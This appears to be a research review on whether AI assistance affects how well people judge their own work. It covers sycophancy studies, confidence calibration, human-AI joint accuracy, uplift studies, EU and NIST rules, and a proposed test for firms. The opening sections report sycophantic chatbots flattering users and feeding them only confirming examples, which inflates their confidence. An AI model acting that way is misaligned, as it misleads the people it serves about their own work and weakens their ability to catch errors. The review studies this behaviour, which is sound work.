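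### Do flattering chatbots make people think their work is better?

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and praise them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that repeated praise can make people overconfident in their abilities. People discount a colleague's praise if they suspect flattery, but *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that they generally don't suspect an AI of having a motive to flatter them.

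Flattering chatbots seem to improve people's general opinion of themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. After short conversations about politics with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic answers made people surer that they had behaved well in a personal conflict. But neither finding shows whether people would overestimate their score on a task.

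The closest evidence on that comes from Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They asked 557 people to find a rule for three-number sequences, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fitted the rule.

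| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Batista and Griffiths explain the result with Bayes' rule:

P(rule | example) ∝ P(example | rule) × P(rule)

Suppose someone thinks "goes up by two" and "all even" are equally likely. The chatbot then shows 8-10-12, which we can assume is four times as likely under the first rule, because fewer sequences fit it. The person's confidence in "goes up by two" rises from 50% to 80%, and another such example raises it to 94%. But the chatbot chose these examples because they fit the guess, so they provide no evidence about whether the guess is right. The same increase in confidence would be justified if the examples were random.

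The ordinary chatbot had a small effect of five points. The difference from the random group was much larger, mainly because people who saw random examples learned that they were wrong. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so we don't know how confident people would have become by testing their own sequences.

Praise wasn't necessary for the effect. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with the ordinary chatbot. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that one-sided facts made people more certain of their political views, while validation made them enjoy the conversation more. So an analyst should probably worry less about a chatbot that praises a report than about one that finds only evidence that supports the report.

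*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a more recent study, found little effect of sycophancy on average confidence. In it, 200 people discussed policy questions with GPT-5.4 mini, which was told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or very sycophantic, or given no special instructions. Average confidence in their opinions rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between the versions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the version given no special instructions, though this result was less certain after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

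In a second experiment, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the same four versions. A language model graded the emails before and after revision, and the final grades were about the same in all four groups. Naveed and Fain don't report what people thought of their own emails. Comparing those opinions with the grades would have shown directly whether flattery makes people overrate their work.

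People may not notice when a chatbot goes along with their misconceptions. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 novices debug machine-learning programs with two chatbots based on GPT-4.1, one of which did this. The novices did worse with that chatbot, but 71% noticed no difference between the two, and on average they rated both equally helpful and reliable. The study was small, and it measured people's opinions of the chatbots, not of their own debugging.

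### Overrating the AI or overrating oneself?

The first law school experiment gives a rough idea of how much each contributes, because Fernandes and colleagues asked people to estimate ChatGPT's score alone (17.7), their own score with it (16.5) and their own score without it (11.6). Suppose people think of their assisted score as a mixture of the other two:

estimate with AI = w × estimate for ChatGPT + (1 − w) × estimate for oneself alone

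The three estimates fit if people gave ChatGPT about four fifths of the weight (w ≈ 0.8). Applying the same weight to the actual scores (13.7 for ChatGPT and 9.5 for unaided people) predicts an assisted score of 12.9, close to the actual average of 13.0.

People overrated ChatGPT by 4.0 problems and themselves by 2.1. With these weights, overrating ChatGPT contributed 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.2 problems to the overestimate, and overrating themselves contributed 0.2 × 2.1 = 0.4. So nearly nine tenths of the overestimate came from overrating ChatGPT. This estimate uses only group averages, and the unaided score comes from a different sample. The figures for people who used ChatGPT only to check their answers are also evidence against this conclusion, though the table they come from contains an error.

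Using ChatGPT doesn't seem to have inflated people's opinion of what they could do alone. They guessed that they would have solved 11.6 problems without it, while people who worked alone in the second experiment believed they had solved 13.6. Actual unaided scores were nearly the same in both samples. Using AI may even have made people more modest about their own ability, but the comparison is imperfect because the second experiment offered a bonus for accurate estimates, and guessing how you would have done is different from judging work you have just finished.

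To tell whether AI changes people's view of themselves or their view of the AI, researchers could give everyone the same AI answers and randomly vary one thing, such as the AI's stated confidence, the length of its explanations or how much it praises the user. Another group would work without AI. Everyone would then estimate the AI's score, their own score on the task and their score on 20 new problems without AI, before solving those problems alone. If praise raised people's estimates for the new problems from 10 to 12 but they still solved 10, it would have changed their view of themselves. If it raised only their estimates of the AI's score and the assisted score, it would have changed their view of the AI.

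## Can self-assessment be improved, and do decisions improve with it?

Feedback can improve people's calibration, and in some experiments people who received it also made better decisions, though this may be mainly because they had learned the task. Very few experiments have tested whether people can get better at telling which of their answers are wrong, the skill that would help them most in catching an AI's errors.

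### What good self-assessment is worth

Suppose an analyst uses a chatbot to answer 100 questions, gets 30 wrong, and has time to recheck 30 answers. Rechecking 30 at random would find nine errors on average. If the analyst was less confident in every wrong answer than in any right one, rechecking the 30 answers they were least confident in would find all 30 errors.

People who took the law school test with ChatGPT had an average AUROC of 0.62. To see how many errors they would find, assume that confidence follows a bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong answers. Then

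AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where d is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to a d of only 0.43, so the two curves mostly overlap.

| AUROC | Errors found by rechecking 30 answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.62 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 1 | 30 |

Calibration doesn't affect these numbers, but it matters when the analyst has to decide how many answers to recheck. An analyst with an AUROC of 0.62 who thinks only 15 answers are wrong, and so rechecks only 15, will find about 7 errors instead of 12.

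On some tasks, people's confidence is even less useful. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026) reports an average meta-d′ of 0.13 for people guided by an AI, where zero would mean that their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People guided by a human did no better, at 0.09.

### When the analyst and the chatbot disagree

Confidence can also help people decide whom to believe. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that it helps only if it distinguishes right judgements from wrong ones. They draw on a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, in which pairs of people judged which of two displays contained a pattern with higher contrast. Pairs benefited from sharing how confident they were if both members were about equally good at the task. If one was much better, combining their judgements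 did harm. In a later study, pairs gained more when their members had higher metacognitive sensitivity.

Lee and colleagues present no new data, and they are mostly concerned with the AI's sensitivity. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, work out how large the gain should be. In the simplest version of their model, one partner always has the same confidence, the other's confidence varies, and the pair always goes with whichever partner is more likely to be right. Their joint accuracy is

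c × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

with r = (logit c − logit θ) ÷ d − d ÷ 2

Here c is the accuracy of the partner with constant confidence, θ is the accuracy of the second partner, and d is, as above, how far apart the second partner's confidence is for right and wrong answers. Logit p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The first part of the formula covers questions on which the second partner is too unsure to be followed, and the last part covers the rest.

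Li and Steyvers let the AI's confidence vary, but the formula works equally well if the analyst's varies instead. Suppose an analyst and a chatbot are each right 70% of the time, and the chatbot always says it is 70% sure. If the analyst always says 70% too, both are perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show whose answer to use when they disagree, so their joint accuracy stays at 70%. If the analyst's confidence varies and has an AUROC of 0.62, joint accuracy rises to 74%. It reaches 78% with an AUROC of 0.75 and 83% with 0.9.

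So calibration alone doesn't help the analyst. It still matters, because the analyst has to compare their own confidence with the chatbot's. An analyst whose confidence ratings are all 20 points too high will overrule the chatbot too often, even if those ratings separate right answers from wrong ones well.

The formula assumes that the partners' errors are unrelated, so it usually overstates the gains. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, and unaided people were right on 62.5% of all items. If Sonnet had flagged every error and people had answered those items instead, joint accuracy would have been 87% under the formula's assumption. But people were right on only 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong, so joint accuracy would actually have been 78%.

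The gain also disappears when one partner is much more accurate than the other. If the chatbot is right 97% of the time and the analyst 70%, an AUROC of 0.75 leaves their joint accuracy at 97%. The analyst should then rarely overrule the chatbot based on their own confidence. Knowing which answers are doubtful would still help if the analyst could check them in a reliable source.

Li and Steyvers tested the model with 110 people, who watched three-second animations and judged which of four colours had the most dots. After giving an answer and a confidence rating, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their minds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five AIs. The last column gives the formula's result for a person who is right 55% of the time.

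| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The least accurate AI helped people more than three more accurate ones did, because people could tell from its confidence ratings when to ignore it. But participants could learn what the ratings meant because they saw the right answer after each of the 100 animations, feedback that an analyst seldom gets.

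The experiment varied the AI's sensitivity, not people's own. In two experiments on judging moving dots, *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026) found that people with better metacognitive skills came closer to using advice as they should have. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that training those skills would help.

### Do overconfident people reject good advice?

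The evidence usually cited that decisions improve with self-assessment comes from *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). In that study, 249 people worked through two sets of six logic problems, with four more problems in between. They first answered each problem alone, then saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. The AI was right on four of the six problems in each set. After each set, people estimated how many of their final answers were right.

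The researchers then divided people by whether they had underestimated, correctly estimated or overestimated their score on the first set.

| | Underestimated | Correct | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Ended up right when they had been wrong and the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Stayed right when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

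He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. The clearest sign of this is in the third row, where people who overestimated their scores usually failed to take the AI's right answers when their own were wrong. Overconfidence is a harder explanation for the last row, where these people gave up their own right answers when the AI was wrong at least as often as anyone else.

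The larger problem is that the grouping is partly circular. Suppose two people both think they got four problems right. One accepted a piece of good advice and did get four, while the other rejected it and got three. Only the second counts as overestimating. Rejecting good advice lowers people's scores, so it would put people in the overestimating group even if overconfidence did not affect how they used advice.

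Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, avoided some of this by asking people how confident they were before showing them the AI's answer. In the first of three studies, 94 people predicted whether each of 20 individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, and the AI was right about 15 of the 20. People with a higher calibration error were more likely to end up wrong both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34).

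But people who are bad at predicting incomes will tend to have higher calibration error and more wrong final answers, however they use the AI. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of reliance partly reflect how well people do alone. Overconfidence plausibly makes people reject good advice, but these results don't establish that. To establish it, researchers have to change people's confidence and see whether their decisions change.

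### Training people to judge themselves

Several experiments have tested ways to improve people's self-assessment or otherwise change how they think about their work with AI. The table shows how people who got each intervention differed from those who didn't.

| Intervention | Calibration | Sensitivity | Decisions or work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial on people's mistakes | Unclear | Not reported | No clear change | Four practice problems |
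| Thinking of reasons to be wrong | Better | Not reported | More accurate without AI | More mental effort |
| Betting on answers | No clear change | Not reported | More accurate without AI | Small payments |
| Feedback on confidence | Better | Not reported | More accurate with and without AI | 20 practice cases |
| Showing the AI's confidence | No clear change | Not reported | More caution towards the AI, no gain in accuracy | Little |
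| Feedback on use of the AI | No clear change | No clear change | Fewer requests for full answers, better unaided scores | A screen after each problem |
| Prompts to plan the task | Not reported | Not reported | Better writing | More effort, and people found the AI less helpful |

The tutorial in He and colleagues' experiment gave half of the participants feedback on the four problems between the two sets, including the right answer and, if they had chosen a wrong one, why it was wrong. Among the 87 people who received the tutorial and had misjudged their score on the first set, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14 on the second.

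This isn't good evidence that the tutorial worked. The analysis left out everyone who had guessed their first score exactly. Some of the others had been unlucky the first time, so the group's average error would probably have fallen without any tutorial. After the tutorial, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among people who had underestimated themselves and rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves. He and colleagues think the tutorial harmed the first group and helped the second, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. When they compared people with and without the tutorial on the second set, they found no clear difference in accuracy or reliance.

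In their second study, Ma and colleagues took the AI away and randomly assigned 241 people to one of three kinds of help or to a proper control group that got none. Each person predicted 20 incomes and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

Before giving a rating, one group had to write down which facts about the person pointed to the opposite prediction and the most likely reason they could be wrong. They had lower calibration error and made more accurate predictions than the control group. But they found the task more complex and mentally demanding than the other groups did, and they seemed to like it less.

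A second group could bet up to ten coins, worth five cents in total, on each prediction. They also predicted more accurately than the control group, but their calibration was no better. Ma and colleagues suggest that the stakes were too low. The rules may have been a bigger problem. A right prediction won the amount of the bet and a wrong one lost it, so anyone more than 50% sure would win the most on average by betting all ten coins. They had no reason to work out whether they were 60% or 90% sure. Paying them by Brier score would give them a reason, though the bonus for accurate self-estimates in the law school experiment didn't help either.

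The third group first made 20 extra predictions. After each, they saw the right answer and whether their confidence had been too high, too low or about right. They then saw their calibration curve and a summary, such as that they tended to be overconfident. In the main task, they were better calibrated and more accurate than the control group, and they didn't report a worse experience. The training took extra time and required 20 cases with known answers.

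People couldn't tell that the training had worked. The control group had the worst calibration, but its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the first and third groups did. Asking staff how well they judge their own work is therefore unlikely to identify those who need training.

The training may not have changed people's confidence. Calibration error depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and all three groups became more accurate. Suppose someone is 80% confident on average and gets 65% of predictions right. If practice raises their accuracy to 72%, the gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 15 points to 8, even if their confidence stays the same. The third group had also practised on 20 more cases with answers, so they may have just learned what predicts a high income.

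### What happened when trained people used AI

In their third study, Ma and colleagues gave the feedback session to 57 people but not to the other 60. Everyone then predicted 20 incomes, first alone and then after seeing the AI's prediction and confidence.

People who had the feedback were better calibrated. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever of the two was more confident. Their final predictions were more accurate. They ended up wrong less often when the AI was right, but not clearly less often when the AI was wrong.

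Most of the gain seems to have come before people with feedback saw the AI's advice. On their own, they were right 78% of the time, slightly better than the AI's 75%, and seeing its advice didn't clearly improve their accuracy. Ma and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed, a stricter test of how well people use advice. In those cases, people with feedback were not clearly more accurate than people without it.

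So the session probably improved people's ability to predict incomes more than their ability to decide when to trust the AI. A better control group would have practised on the same 20 cases and seen the right answers, but received no information about their confidence. If the full session still led to better decisions than this practice alone, the information about confidence would explain the difference.

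The feedback training also led to *more* errors when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right, because people with feedback were more likely than those without it to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Such cases can be common even when the AI is well calibrated. In the first study, the AI's confidence averaged 60% on ten cases, half of the total, and it was right on six of them. Anyone who rejected the AI's answer whenever it was unsure would have rejected those six correct answers.

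### Showing how the AI reasons and how sure it is

Showing people an AI's confidence hasn't reliably helped, though it could give them a reason to doubt an answer. In Ma and colleagues' first study, 50 people saw the AI's confidence and 44 saw only its predictions. Those who saw its confidence followed the AI less, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy and calibration were no better.

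In the experiment on white blood cells, only the display that understated how often the AI was right improved the novices' calibration. Understating an AI's reliability is a dubious remedy in ordinary work, because people might then reject good advice.

When an AI doesn't display its confidence, people tend to overestimate how confident it is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026) found that their estimates depend partly on how quickly the AI answers. One of its experiments suggests that telling people the AI's overall accuracy can prevent the overestimate. This is easy to do, but the finding concerns people's beliefs about the AI and doesn't show that they judge their own work better.

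Lee and colleagues suggest telling people about the AI's metacognitive sensitivity too. The interface could show it on a scale like a thermometer, or people could spend five to ten minutes watching one AI whose confidence is informative and one whose confidence isn't. Both ideas are sensible, especially since Li and Steyvers' participants had 100 rounds of feedback to learn the same thing, but Lee and colleagues haven't tested them.

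Explanations may help experts recognize what they don't know. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which domain experts could do a task themselves or delegate it to an AI, with money at stake. Explanations of how the AI made its predictions improved the experts' knowledge of their own limits. This can help them delegate, because an expert who knows which cases they handle badly can give those to the AI and keep the rest.

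He and colleagues' explanations had no such effect. Their system highlighted the phrases the AI had weighted most in each logic problem, but this changed neither how accurately people judged their scores nor how they used the advice. Most people found the highlights only slightly helpful. The difference may arise because experts already have their own way of making a prediction, which they can compare with the AI's. Koch's model predicts that explanations will improve calibration when they show people where their reasoning differs from the AI's, which a few highlighted phrases may not do for a novice.

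### Answering before seeing the AI

People who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer find out how hard it is and can notice when the AI disagrees with them. In *Harder Than You Think*, people judged themselves more accurately when help came after a delay, which suggests that answering first could improve calibration.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice isn't enough by itself. Everyone in the experiments by He and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Li and Steyvers did this, and many still misjudged their performance or used the advice badly. Because nobody saw the advice first, these experiments can't show whether answering first helped.

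*Beyond Awareness* (2025) compared working without AI, answering before seeing the AI, and using an AI tailored to the person. It concludes that designers should consider personality traits, including how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, as well as self-confidence. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest that when people are asked to think of reasons they might be wrong, those who enjoy thinking hard may accept the extra work, while others may just type something to get to the next question.

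The benefit of answering first may show up only later. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, cite a study in which students had to come up with their own ideas before consulting a chatbot. These students did no better at first, but they gained the most on a later task without AI.

Immediate feedback on answers has better support than asking people to answer first. Feedback reduced the influence of the AI's confidence in Li and colleagues' income experiment, and people rejected more wrong advice when Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payment. But feedback requires known answers, and firms need analysts for questions whose answers they don't already have. A firm could still base feedback on old reports whose claims have since proved right or wrong.

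### Feedback on how people use AI

People may not need better self-assessment to make better decisions about AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested a different kind of feedback, which described how learners were using the assistant. Learners practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-item test alone. After each practice problem, some saw a short note written by a language model, which covered what they had asked the assistant to do, what that meant for their own practice, and something to watch for next time.

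Among the 558 learners who had an assistant, the notes reduced the share of problems on which people asked for the complete answer from about 16.5% to 11.5%. Average test scores were about 65.5% with the notes and 60% without them. The interval for that difference runs from just below zero to about 11 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even with the notes, learners scored about the same as those who had practised without AI, who averaged 65%.

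The notes seem to have worked mainly by making learners less likely to keep asking for complete answers. Learners with and without notes were about equally likely to ask for at least one. But after doing so, learners without notes asked for another complete answer 70% of the time, compared with 56% for learners with notes.

The notes did not clearly change learners' self-assessment. Learners who got the notes along with an ordinary assistant underestimated their test scores by 0.60 of an item on average, against 0.53 for those who had only the assistant. Average AUROC was higher with the notes (0.75 against 0.70), but among learners who also earned points for using less help, it was lower with them (0.72 against 0.76). These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

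This is less surprising given what the notes contained. The researchers instructed the language model never to indicate whether an answer was right, and learners in every group already saw the correct solution after each problem. The notes therefore gave learners no new information about their accuracy. They dealt with whether someone who had read a solution had also practised finding one.

The notes gave learners a little more to read after each problem, but they didn't make practice feel harder. Offering more points for using less help worked less well. It reduced overall use of the assistant but didn't clearly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. Learners offered the points also reported more mental effort than those given the notes.

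Other interventions do make the work feel harder, and people may think less of the AI as a result. Kewenig and colleagues randomly divided 297 knowledge workers into two groups and asked them to write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, one group used an interface that made them spell out their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. That group wrote better first briefs, and also better second briefs, when everyone used the ordinary interface. There was also some evidence that they remembered more about the topics three days later.

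Yet the people who had to plan rated the AI as less helpful and the task as more demanding. Kewenig and colleagues suggest that how easy the work feels can lead people to undervalue support that helps them. The ratings covered the AI and the effort, so they don't show whether people misjudged the quality of their briefs. But if an employer asked staff to choose the interface that felt more helpful, they might well choose the one that produced worse work.

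## Should this be measured whenever an AI system is deployed?

Self-assessment probably doesn't need to be measured every time an AI system is deployed. Measuring it makes sense where people have to catch an AI's mistakes and missing one would have serious consequences. It also takes little extra work to add to a study that already scores people's work with and without AI. But for many everyday uses, a proper test would take more effort than it is worth, and the results become harder to interpret as the AI improves.

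### What developers and regulators ask for now

Developers mostly test the AI itself. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports what the model can do and how they tested its safety. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), these tests rely on benchmarks, attempts to provoke harmful output, and people who judge the output without using it. Some developers also run uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI. The paper criticises those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods.

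They want developers to score people working alone, the AI working alone and people working with the AI, and to report

uplift = score with AI ÷ score without AI

An uplift of 2 means that people did twice as well with AI, whether they thought it had made no difference or had made them ten times better.

At least one recent uplift study recorded people's confidence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve with either several language models or only ordinary web resources. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%. Both groups were very overconfident, but when people said they were 100% sure, those with the models were right about 45% of the time and those without them about 35%.

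Zhang and colleagues conclude that people with the models were better calibrated. That is true at moderate to high confidence, but people with the models were also more confident overall, so they may have been more overconfident on average. For example, if people without a model were typically 20% confident and got 5% right, while people with one were typically 50% confident and got 17% right, overconfidence would be 15 points without a model and 33 with one. The study was also small, and the researchers alternated the conditions for ten of the participants instead of assigning them at random.

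*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of laboratory work with or without language models. About 5% of those with the models and 7% of those without completed the core tasks. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with the models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Participants also rated their own performance on a standard workload questionnaire, and the two groups gave similar ratings. But participants weren't predicting their scores, so researchers can't calculate the error by comparing these ratings with the actual scores.

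*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a standard of 33 guidelines for such trials, also focuses on how well people perform.

NIST, the US standards agency, has mostly asked users to rate the AI rather than their own performance. In a pilot evaluation (NIST, 2025), people used chatbots to plan meals, plan trips or learn about a TV series without spoilers. They rated how accurate, complete and satisfying the information was, whether they had got it quickly and whether they trusted the chatbot. The agency's research on measuring trust in automation informed the questions, according to NIST's *Human-Centered SI*. Only the testers trying to make the chatbots break their rules had to count their own successes.

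The pilot came close to measuring whether users notice errors. In one example, a chatbot's risk score was 0 out of 10 based on users' answers about whether it had revealed spoilers, but 3.3 based on annotators' checks for broken rules. The scores aren't directly comparable, because a chatbot could also break the rules by withholding harmless information. But users could easily have missed some spoilers, since someone who hasn't seen a series can't always tell that the chatbot has given away the ending. Asking users and annotators the same question about the same conversations would show which errors users missed.

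NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind in September 2026. It has also drafted a method for organisations to design tests around their own goals, and these tests could measure self-assessment.

Users of health software are asked similar questions about ease of use. NORC's *THIA User Testing Summary* (2026) reports that six caregivers tried an AI assistant for people who care for older relatives and filled in a ten-item questionnaire on how easy it was to use. That assistant is a research tool. For medical devices, 2016 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends more extensive testing, which includes observing at least 15 people from each group of users, recording their errors and interviewing them about what went wrong. Those interviews can reveal whether someone noticed a mistake, but they don't measure how well people judge their own work.

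Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to stay aware that they may rely on the system too readily, which the Act calls automation bias. But someone can be aware of automation bias and still be unable to tell which of the system's answers are wrong, and the article doesn't require developers to measure whether overseers can tell.

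These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*). The rules for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, indicates in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for other high-risk systems will follow in 2028.

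Koch comes close to proposing a standard measure, arguing that understanding AI's effects requires tracking output, understanding, self-assessment and calibration together. Koch also argues that schools increasingly need tasks that students can't delegate to AI, and that firms should manage productivity and professional skill as separate outcomes. But Koch doesn't set out a test for developers to run before releasing a system. Adding Koch's measures to the three-way comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues want would provide most of such a test.

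### The case for measuring it

An accuracy score doesn't show whether users can tell when to check. Analysts at two firms might both get 90% of their claims right, but only those at the first firm tend to doubt the claims they got wrong. If both firms recheck the claims their analysts were least sure of, only the first will find many errors.

Testing the AI by itself can't reveal this difference. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks acknowledges that such benchmarks are less effective for uses in which a person stays involved.

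Firms also use what people say about AI to decide whether to adopt it. For example, they survey staff about time saved or ask users whether the AI's answers were accurate, as NIST did. A test of self-assessment would help them decide how much to trust these reports. If staff overestimated their scores by four points out of 20 and were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, the firm would have good reason to doubt their view that the chatbot rarely makes mistakes.

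Human oversight is only useful if the overseer notices when something is wrong. Shi and colleagues had people judge whether a household robot should carry out various plans. On detailed, unsafe plans, groups of raters gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. With help, they did better on the safe plans. The comparison wasn't randomised, but a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this kind of rise in approvals of unsafe plans.

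The data can also be easy to collect. An uplift study that has scored answers and a control group needs only one more question at the end, such as "How many of the 20 do you think you got right?" Answering it takes each person a few seconds, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### The case against

The case for requiring developers to measure how well people judge their own performance is less clear if AI doesn't make that judgment worse, and the evidence on average calibration is mixed. People in the second law school experiment overestimated themselves about equally with and without ChatGPT, Cheatle and Banks found worse calibration with AI, and Zhang and colleagues found better calibration in some respects. But an analyst who overestimates their score by four problems out of 20 will check too little whether or not AI is the cause, and a firm that relies on that analyst to catch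 errors needs to know. The mixed evidence is still a good argument against a rule covering every deployment, because it would require measurement everywhere to address a harm that may occur only in some places.

A developer could also get a flattering result by choosing easy questions. In the first law school experiment, people who scored 14, 15 and 16 all estimated their scores at about 17.5 on average. If they gave the same estimate on an easier test and scored 17.5, they would look perfectly calibrated, and on an even easier one they would underestimate their scores. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the questions, preferably by sampling from the work people will do with the system. Reports of overestimation should also include the scores, because overestimation tends to shrink as a test gets easier (the hard-easy effect).

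Much of the work people do with AI has no agreed way to score it. Two experts may disagree about how good a market report is, and even simple output can be hard to judge. In NIST's pilot, annotators couldn't tell whether a chatbot had broken its rules in 111 of 964 annotations, although the rules concerned things like TV spoilers and dietary restrictions.

A firm can partly get around this by checking a report's factual claims one at a time. It can also ask the analyst to predict the grade that an independent expert will give the whole report. By having two experts grade each report, the firm can learn how precise the comparison between predicted and actual grades can be. If the experts typically differ by eight points out of 100, an analyst whose prediction is off by six hasn't shown poor judgement.

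Developers might also reduce overestimation by making everyone less confident. If a warning had persuaded people using ChatGPT in the second law school experiment to lower their estimates by four problems, average overestimation would have fallen from 3.8 to about −0.2. Their AUROC could have stayed at 0.62, leaving them no better at choosing which answers to recheck, and they might have started rejecting right answers. Developers should therefore have to report overestimation and AUROC separately, so that an improvement in one can't hide a lack of improvement in the other.

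The hardest objection to answer is that a firm could skip self-assessment and count how many of the AI's errors people catch. That count is closer to what the firm cares about, and a developer can't improve it just by changing how confident people feel. A firm that can run only one kind of test should choose this one.

The firm would also need to count the right answers that people reject. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong. If people correct 40% of the errors, they remove eight. But if they also replace 1% of the 980 right answers with wrong ones, they add about ten. The reviewed answers then contain about 22 errors, two more than without review.

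Self-assessment still adds some information that a count of corrected errors misses. Confidence ratings can capture people's doubts about errors they didn't correct. The count also can't show whether people's accounts of the AI's benefits are reliable, or whether they know what they can do without the AI.

Testing people can take months, and the developer may release another model before the test is finished. To avoid repeating every uplift study, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running another human study only for spot checks or when the prediction crosses a set threshold. Benchmark scores would probably be worse at predicting how accurately people judge their own performance, because people's confidence also depends on how the AI presents its answers. It would be more practical to keep the same questions and retest a small group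 on the ones the new model gets wrong.

### A workable test

Suppose a large firm wants to test a chatbot before giving it to its analysts. It randomly assigns some analysts to use the chatbot and others to work without AI. Both groups keep web search and their other usual tools, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, so that the comparison doesn't understate how well analysts work without AI. The firm also scores the chatbot alone to see whether the analysts improve on its answers.

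| Part | Questions | What analysts do | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 20, with the AI wrong as often as usual | Answer, then estimate their score | Overestimation |
| Error-rich work | 20 more, with the AI wrong on ten | Answer and give a percentage confidence in each | AUROC, errors caught, right answers rejected |
| Unaided test a few weeks later | 20 new ones | Predict their score, then answer without AI | Unaided skill and whether they know it |

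The test should use errors the chatbot has made, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, the firm will need to run it on about 200 questions with known answers to find ten errors. The test should then use the saved answers, because the chatbot might get those questions right if asked again.

Ordinary work comes first because analysts will probably trust the chatbot less after seeing it fail on half of the questions. For the same reason, the firm shouldn't use the part with those failures to judge how overconfident people normally are. Asking for confidence ratings only in that part also keeps the ratings from affecting the ordinary work.

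People will probably catch a larger share of errors in the error-rich part than in daily work. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for objects in images resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An analyst who sees one chatbot error a week may likewise miss errors they would catch in a test full of them. The firm should treat the share of errors caught in this part as an upper estimate. It should also compare that share with the share of the same questions that unaided analysts get right, to see how much harm the chatbot's wrong answers do.

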